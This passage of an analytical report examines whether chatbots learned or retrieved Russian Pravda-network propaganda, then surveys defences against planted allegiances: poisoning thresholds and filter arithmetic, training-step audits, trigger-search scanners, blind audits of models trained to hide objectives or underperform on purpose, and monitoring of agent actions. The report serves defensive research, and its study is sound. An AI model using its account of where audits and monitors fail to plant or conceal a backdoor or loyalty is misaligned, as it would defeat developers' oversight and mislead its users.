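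The pattern is also weaker evidence against training as the source than the authors suggest. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda references would appear across many kinds of question. But a model is also most likely to learn a false claim when few other documents in its training data contradict it, so a chatbot that had *learned* Pravda's stories should do worst on obscure questions too.

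The 21 false answers are also hard to attribute. Gemini gave 14 of them without ever citing Pravda. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, or guessed.

### Separating the two routes

Researchers can test whether a chatbot learned a claim or looked it up, though most of the available tests can confirm only one of the two. A false claim that NewsGuard tested can serve as an example. In February 2025, the Russian influence operation Storm-1516 staged a video in which supposed fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether this had happened, and four said that it had.

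The simplest test is whether the claim is newer than the model's training data. One chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit in early March. Developers need months to collect text, train a model on it and release the result, so the four chatbots almost certainly did not learn the story in training, but looked it up or went along with the question. The blogger ndurner objected to the whole audit on similar grounds, pointing out that some of its claims arose after GPT's training data ended. The test can't prove that a chatbot learned an older claim, because the chatbot may have looked it up even if it was in the training data.

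A real link is direct evidence that a chatbot retrieved a page. Models sometimes invent web addresses, but Alyukov and colleagues found no invented ones. A link doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, because chatbots often cite sources that contradict what they have just written, and a model might attach a link to something it would have said anyway. Researchers could run a stronger test by hiding the page from the search tool and asking again. If the chatbot then stopped describing the burning effigy, that would show the page was the cause.

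Now suppose a developer releases a model in late 2026 whose training data include web pages from 2025. The date no longer rules out either training or search as the source. The next step would be to switch search off and repeat the question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. In *Stochastic lies*, an earlier audit of three chatbots on Russian claims, up to 53% of a chatbot's answers differed from its other answers to the same prompts.

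Without search, a false answer must come from the weights, but the model need not have read the story. It may be agreeing with the question or guessing from what it knows about the war. Researchers could estimate this by asking about a comparable event that they had invented and nobody had ever published. If the model repeats the real propaganda claim at a rate of $r_{\text{on}}$ with search and $r_{\text{off}}$ without it, and accepts the invented event at a rate of $c$ without search, then

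$$\text{learned}\approx r_{\text{off}}-c,\qquad \text{effect of search}=r_{\text{on}}-r_{\text{off}}$$

Suppose the three rates were 40%, 15% and 12%. Training would account for about 3 percentage points and search for 25. Search can also lower the rate if it turns up a correction. The difficult part is inventing an event as believable as the propaganda, since any difference in plausibility would look like learning.

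An open-weight model makes this test cleaner because researchers can download it and run it on their own computers without a search tool, whereas a company may change how its chatbot works without telling users. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four such models on ten Russian narratives about Ukraine, including the claim that Ukrainians and Russians are "one people". All four shared the same base, and developers had adapted three of them for particular language communities. The model adapted for Ukrainian users showed the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. These answers reflect the models' weights, but the narratives appear in speeches, books and decades of news reports, so the results can't show whether any model was trained on Pravda articles. Results for an open model may also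 not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini.

To find out where a model learned a claim, researchers can search the training corpus if its developer has published it. If nothing in the corpus mentions Azov fighters burning an effigy, the model probably got the idea elsewhere, though a keyword search could miss translations and paraphrases. If the corpus contains the story, the model could have learned it there. But by 2026 many of the pages that mention the effigy would be fact-checks or articles about the audits. A model could know the story mainly as an example of Russian disinformation, and Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checks in training data may greatly improve a model's answers to questions about such claims.

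Researchers can also test whether the model completes passages from Pravda articles, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from Chinese state media. A close match on a long and unusual passage is good evidence that the model trained on that text. It is weaker evidence that the text came from Pravda, which copies nearly everything from other outlets. To trace it to Pravda, researchers would need to test wording that only the network had published, such as its mistranslations. A model that reproduced one of those probably learned it from the network or a site quoting it. Because a model can learn a claim without memorising its wording, a failed completion is little evidence that the claim was absent from its training data. Completing a passage also doesn't show that the model treats the claim as true.

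The only way to test whether the Pravda pages caused a model to repeat a claim is to train two models that differ only in whether their corpora contain those pages. If only the model trained with them repeated the claim that the fighters had burned the effigy, the pages would be responsible. The test also needs a third model, trained on a corpus without any version of the story, because removing Pravda's pages would leave the Telegram posts and news sites it copied. If the first two models both repeated the claim and the third did not, the first two had learned it in training, but Pravda's pages had made no difference. Training these models is expensive, so the test would be limited to fairly small ones.

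### What the published evidence shows

The table applies these tests to the main results.

| Result | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots repeat the effigy story in early 2025 | Retrieval, or agreement with the question | The story was about two weeks old |
| Pravda links in NewsGuard's and Alyukov and colleagues' audits | Retrieval | The chatbots linked to the articles |
| At least 95 false answers without a Pravda link in NewsGuard's audit | Unclear | Two chatbots never cite sources, and others may have used different sites |
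| Gemini's 14 false answers to Alyukov and colleagues | Unclear | Gemini chose whether to search |
| Open models accept broad Russian narratives | Weights | The models had no search, but many sources carry the narratives |

Subtracting the 56 answers with Pravda links from the 151 false answers leaves at least 95 false answers without a Pravda link. The true number is higher because some of the 56 were refutations. This is the largest group of answers that could contain claims learned in training, but NewsGuard collected no data that would separate those from claims found on other websites.

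NewsGuard mixes the two routes. It opens its report by accusing the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", then describes how propaganda in training data makes a model more likely to produce false claims. The audit supports the first statement much better than the second. Maristany de las Casas is more careful, writing that limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether large-scale grooming is happening.

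The closest thing to evidence that chatbots learned Pravda claims is a remark from Mistral, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat. Euronews (2025) reports Mistral as saying that the problems NewsGuard had found affected assistants both with and without web search. Without search, the false answers must have come from the model. But Mistral gave no breakdown by claim, and the assistants may have been agreeing with leading questions about events they had never read about.

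DFRLab's test of Llama 3.1 produced stronger evidence that Russian propaganda can enter a model's weights, but the article the model reproduced came from RT, not the Pravda network. None of these results shows Pravda text in any model's weights, but they don't rule it out, because nobody has published the right test on a model recent enough to have trained on the roughly 40,000 articles DFRLab found in Common Crawl in late 2025.

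### How often do chatbots retrieve state media?

Pravda copies much of its material from Russian state outlets, which chatbots can also find directly. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, October 2026) provides the broadest estimate of how often they do. It measured who owns the news media in 77 countries and compared each outlet's share of web traffic with its share of citations by AI systems, but its results on state media cover fewer countries.

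Using a mostly English set of questions, Carragher compared state-controlled outlets' share of AI citations with their share of traffic in 26 countries. None of the five AI systems cited these outlets more than their traffic would predict, and Copilot cited them about half as much as predicted.

The result changed when users wrote in their own country's language. Carragher examined 2,961 citations of domestic news outlets in 16 countries, taken from a public collection of real conversations with AI search tools. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the share of citations that their traffic predicted, while commercial outlets with similar traffic received 0.61 times the predicted share. The AI systems therefore cited state media about 1.65 times as often as comparable private media.

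Russia and China account for most of this. In answers to Russian prompts, 233 of 1,037 citations of Russian outlets (22%) were of state-controlled ones. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts did. But Russian state outlets still received fewer citations than their 29% share of traffic would predict. They did well only compared with large private outlets, which AI systems cited even less.

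The evidence is thin outside a few countries. Russia, China and Vietnam supplied four fifths of the citations, and when Carragher gave each country equal weight, the preference for state media was not statistically significant. Carragher advises treating the findings on AI as hypotheses. The findings also include citations in answers that criticise the source.

Still, the pattern affects how to read other audits. Maristany de las Casas found that language made little difference to how often chatbots cited Russian state sources, but the audit's five languages did not include Russian. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, a multilingual NewsGuard audit, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-answers as failures. Waight and colleagues showed that models give more favourable answers about some governments in those governments' languages.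 If a chatbot can search, part of such a gap between languages could come from the pages it finds, even if its weights were neutral.

### Why the answer matters

A company can correct retrieval almost immediately. It can remove a site from its search results, rank it lower or tell the model to distrust it, and the change reaches every user without retraining. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Retrieval also helps with new stories. In June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets claimed that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. When NPR tested six chatbots in mid-July, all of them rejected the claim, although NPR's question assumed it was true. They had probably found reporting too recent to be in any training corpus.

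Fixes to retrieval can be narrow, though. If a company blocks the Pravda domains, its chatbot will still retrieve the same story from the outlets that Pravda copies. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website in answers to questions in three languages.

A claim the model learned is harder to correct than one it looked up. The developer has to retrain the model, and may not know which answers need correcting. If the developer has published the weights, people will keep using the copies they have downloaded. A learned claim can also affect tasks where the model doesn't search, such as translating a document or writing a story. The experiments on implanted beliefs suggest that it could also influence the model's reasoning about related subjects.

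Developers who mistake one route for the other therefore choose the wrong remedy. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open multilingual model, cites NewsGuard's one-third figure among its reasons for excluding Pravda domains from the training data. Excluding them may well be a good idea, since it takes little effort and could prevent a future problem. But NewsGuard's figure came from finished chatbots, many of which cited Pravda pages they had just looked up. A model trained without any Pravda pages could still find them once it was connected to a search engine.

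## Can a planted allegiance be prevented or found?

TildeOpen's developers could exclude the Pravda network because they knew its web addresses. Filtering by address catches much less once other websites have copied the text, as they had with most of the Chinese state media that Waight and colleagues found. If Kestria's articles spread as widely, developers would need other ways to exclude them or to detect their effects later.

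### Keeping the text out

A developer that records where each document came from can treat some sources with more suspicion than others. Graf and colleagues propose several ways to do this, which have not been tested. They suggest removing user comments or holding them to a stricter standard than the article above them, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to flag text that visitors added in between.

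Website owners could help too. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found comments, so stricter WordPress defaults, such as requiring an account or limiting how fast people can post, would make mass posting much harder.

None of this would stop Kestria's foreign ministry from publishing such material on its own site, because a new article has no earlier copy to compare it with and no comments to strip. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, but the ministry isn't anonymous.

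### The arithmetic of filtering

Filters that examine the text itself have to catch whatever the source rules let through. Suppose N poisoned documents reach such a filter and n of them are enough to change the model. The filter's recall, r, is the share of poisoned documents it removes. To stop the attack, it needs

$$r > 1-\frac{n}{N}$$

If 250 documents are enough to plant an allegiance, a filter must catch more than 97.5% of 10,000 planted documents, or more than 99.75% of 100,000, to prevent it.

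One recent filter comes close to these figures on a different kind of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.4% on 19 poisoned multimodal corpora, which combine text with other media such as images. At that rate, 160 of the 10,000 documents would get through, too few for the attack. But recall fell as low as 90% on some corpora, which would leave 1,000 documents. Filters can do far worse when the poison looks ordinary. Most of the filters tested on a fine-tuning set described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) caught no poisoned examples.

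TraceGuard also removed 5.4% of the clean data. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3's final mix, that would be about 170 million harmless documents. If the corpus also contained 10,000 poisoned documents, only about one in 17,000 of the discarded documents would be poisoned. The filter could therefore stop an attack without the developer learning about it.

The calculation looks better for the developer if implanting a lasting preference takes far more text. If the filter removes a fraction r of an attacker's documents, the attacker has to supply n/(1 − r) documents to get n past it. The table gives this number for three amounts of text that changed models in earlier experiments.

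| Documents that must get through | Filter catches 50% | Filter catches 90% | Filter catches 98.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (gibberish after a trigger) | 500 | 2,500 | about 15,600 |
| 500,000 (a harmful action by an agent) | 1 million | 5 million | about 31 million |
| 7.5 million (how AI models behave in general) | 15 million | 75 million | about 470 million |

The two larger amounts are what researchers chose to use, not the minimum needed. Still, if planting an allegiance takes close to that much text, even a mediocre filter would make it much harder for Kestria to do, and a campaign of that size would be difficult to hide.

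All of this depends on the filter being able to recognise poison. Hu and colleagues point out that their most effective documents stated a rule in ordinary prose, which leaves a filter little to detect. Kestria's articles might contain nothing hidden. A developer who wanted to remove them for favouring Kestria would have to make a political judgement about every article on the border war, and a classifier built to do this could just as easily remove the articles that criticise Kestria.

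### Checking the training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) looks for signs of tampering in how the weights change between checkpoints. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen poisoned checkpoint as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. On backdoors, the method at first scored 0.232, worse than guessing. After the researchers gave it 24 example runs with backdoors for each base model, it scored 0.721.

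The method therefore needed examples of the kind of tampering it was meant to detect, and even then it made many mistakes. The researchers tested it only on fine-tuning, with poison making up between 1% and 50% of the examples. Even 1% is about 6,000 times the share that 250 poisoned documents had in the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues.

Another approach is to repeat parts of the training. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, propose that a trainer declare the data and settings for each step and hand over the weights from before and after it. An auditor then repeats the step with the declared data, updating only the last layers to save time, and rejects it unless

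$$\lVert W_{\text{auditor}}-W_{\text{trainer}}\rVert_2<\epsilon$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of updated weights. The auditor chooses ε to allow for the small differences between honest runs. Each check is about three times as fast as the training step it repeats.

An auditor might not have to check every step. If an insider hid undeclared documents in 250 steps and the auditor repeated a random 1% of all steps, the chance of repeating at least one of those 250 would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. But the check might still detect nothing. Seddik and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and poisoned at least 10% of each affected batch. One document among thousands would move the weights much less, perhaps by less than ε.

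Repeating a step can only expose a trainer who used data other than what they declared. If Kestria's articles are in the declared corpus, every step will pass, so the method protects against insiders but not outside publishers. It also depends on good records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed that developers give an auditor a full training transcript, including the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. The company would have to trust the auditor with its most valuable secrets.

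If a developer keeps the data, it can also try to trace a suspicious answer back to the documents behind it. The classical method estimates how much the loss on that answer, z′, would rise if a document z had been missing from a training set of N documents:

$$\Delta L(z')\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as each pair of weights changes. For a model with 7 billion weights it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can invert it directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore skips this calculation and retrieves the training passages that most resemble the answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients of the model's internal activity instead of its weights, and reports that this can identify the influential documents and the phrases that mattered within them.

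Searching the pretraining data for passages that resemble a model's answer is a poor way to find the source of an allegiance. If a model recommends a Kestrian supplier, the most similar passages may be harmless purchasing guides, even though the preference came from articles about the war. Tracing also has to start from a suspicious answer, so somebody must notice the behaviour first.

### Auditing a finished model

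In a blind audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what its trainers planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such audits by human teams. In one, three of four teams found the hidden objective in a model that Marks and colleagues (2025) had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

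Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They fine-tuned 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

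| What the agent could do | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also read reports of standard stress tests | 30.9% |
| Also push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Also start the model's replies for it, on many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Also have the model write the user's messages, in many generated settings | 53.2% |
| Also have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

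The best results came from methods that need no access to the model's internal activity. Some tools made the agent perform worse because it followed false leads. For example, models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have.

One planted behaviour resembled a preference for a principal. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An agent rarely discovered this when it could only chat with the model. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. In the models with milder training against confession, the agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

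How easily the behaviours could be found depended heavily on how the models had learned them. Some models had trained on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, and others on conversations demonstrating it. Having the document-trained models continue plain text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of audits. The agent succeeded least often, 22.2% of the time across all tools, with models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

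Kestria would also have to rely on documents, so this is mildly encouraging. But the documents in the experiment were concentrated in a late round of fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour trained in so narrowly may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. Kestria's articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens, and all of post-training would come after them. The success rates also don't measure false accusations, because every model in the benchmark was hiding something.

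Auditors without access to the weights have missed narrow loyalties in small models. Forethought may therefore have been too optimistic when it guessed in January 2026 that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models just by questioning them.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Ordinary questions are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the auditor would have to type the trigger by chance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then looks for strings that draw an unusual share of the model's attention or make its output unusually predictable. An approximate version of the trigger often activates the backdoor too, which makes the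 search easier.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and Microsoft says it works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, as a loyalty would. Microsoft also injected the backdoors itself, using several kinds of fine-tuning, and a model might memorise a few hundred documents from a pretraining corpus much less firmly than it does fine-tuning data.

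The scanner's first step may fail when the trigger is a topic rather than a string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter generated 512 texts without any prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on about 800 fine-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender had the weights and knew what behaviour to worry about, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, and instead found strings that would break the safety training of many models. Testing about 24,000 candidates and ranking them by their effect found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the real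 trigger on the list.

That is a serious weakness when the trigger is a secret password, which could be any combination of words, but it matters less for an allegiance. A model loyal to a country has to respond in some way to situations involving that country, and there are fewer than 200 countries to try. Some models in ToxScreen had a similar trigger and wrote negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. An auditor could list governments, large companies and prominent politicians and test every one.

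Researchers can also look for triggers in a model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features of this activity almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected them did not always control the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple probes detected when fine-tuned sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, even when the probes had not been trained on the trigger. Detecting a loyalty this way would be harder, because every capable model has internal features for Kestria, and an auditor would have to distinguish knowing about the country from favouring it.

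### Comparing answers across languages and principals

The simplest method has the best record of finding dispositions that come from pretraining. An auditor asks the same question in two languages, or swaps the names in a scenario, and checks whether the answer changes. Waight and colleagues found the language gap in commercial models this way, and Bladon and Bent used swapped country names on base models. AuditBench, ToxScreen and Microsoft's scanner have been tried only on behaviours that testers added to existing models.

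The number of questions needed depends on the size of the preference. If a neutral model would choose each side half the time, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly

$$m\approx\left(\frac{1.4}{d}\right)^2$$

independent questions. Graf and colleagues' largest base model shifted by 19 percentage points, which about 54 questions would detect. After supervised fine-tuning the shift was 2.6 points, which would take about 2,900.

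Even a precise measurement may not be enough, because clean models aren't neutral. After the same fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues' clean models chose the company that the poison favoured between 51.3% and 56.5% of the time, depending on their size. The largest poisoned model chose it 54.0% of the time, so an auditor without a clean model of the same size would have had no reason to suspect it.

Comparing many principals helps with this problem. If a model prefers Kestrian suppliers to otherwise identical ones from every similar country, the preference is unusual whatever the model's general biases. The auditor still wouldn't know whether someone had planted the preference or the corpus just contained a lot of Kestrian text. The cause matters a great deal to a developer looking for an attacker, though hardly at all to a bank choosing a model.

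### Checking actions before they run

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does than to guarantee clean data. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, limit it to approved commands, screen each action with a classifier, or ask a person to confirm anything risky. These measures work without anyone knowing the trigger, whether the cause is a poisoned corpus, a malicious insider or an ordinary mistake. The backdoored agents in their experiment could do harm only by running one particular command, so blocking that command would have prevented the harm.

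The checks are much less useful when the harm comes from the model's judgement. A model that ranks a Kestrian bid first, or leaves a weakness out of a security report, takes no forbidden action. To catch this kind of harm, a reviewer would have to redo some of the work independently, preferably with a model from another developer, because a monitor built on the same base model might share the allegiance. Forethought also warns that a password which switches off a model's safeguards could be used against the models monitoring it.

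### What companies record and what they must disclose

Forethought sorts research on secret loyalties by how well AI companies might protect their training. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from secretly replacing a model it has released, audits the finished model, and keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data. Plan B leaves out the records, and Plan C includes only the audits. Forethought suspects that leading companies are at Plan C.

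A rough research note suggests putting about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. It favors Plan A as the long-term solution and estimates that companies will more likely than not have adopted it by the time these attacks could be catastrophic. But if very capable AI arrives within a few years, companies may not have built the record-keeping for Plan A in time, so research for Plan B is more urgent. Plan C gets little because machine learning can't stop someone from swapping one model for another.

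In much of the proposed research, one team plants a loyalty and another tries to find or remove it. One open question is whether defenders could train several passwords of their own into a model and, by removing those, also remove an unknown one. These proposals mostly concern insiders and hackers. Tamper-proof records would let a developer count Kestria's articles in a corpus and, if it could afford to, train a smaller model without them, but they would not keep the articles out of the corpus.

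The law gives outsiders much less detail. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, not individual documents. A summary could therefore show that Kestria's news agency was a major source, but not that hundreds of other sites had reprinted its articles. It also wouldn't show how often the developer repeated the text from each domain.
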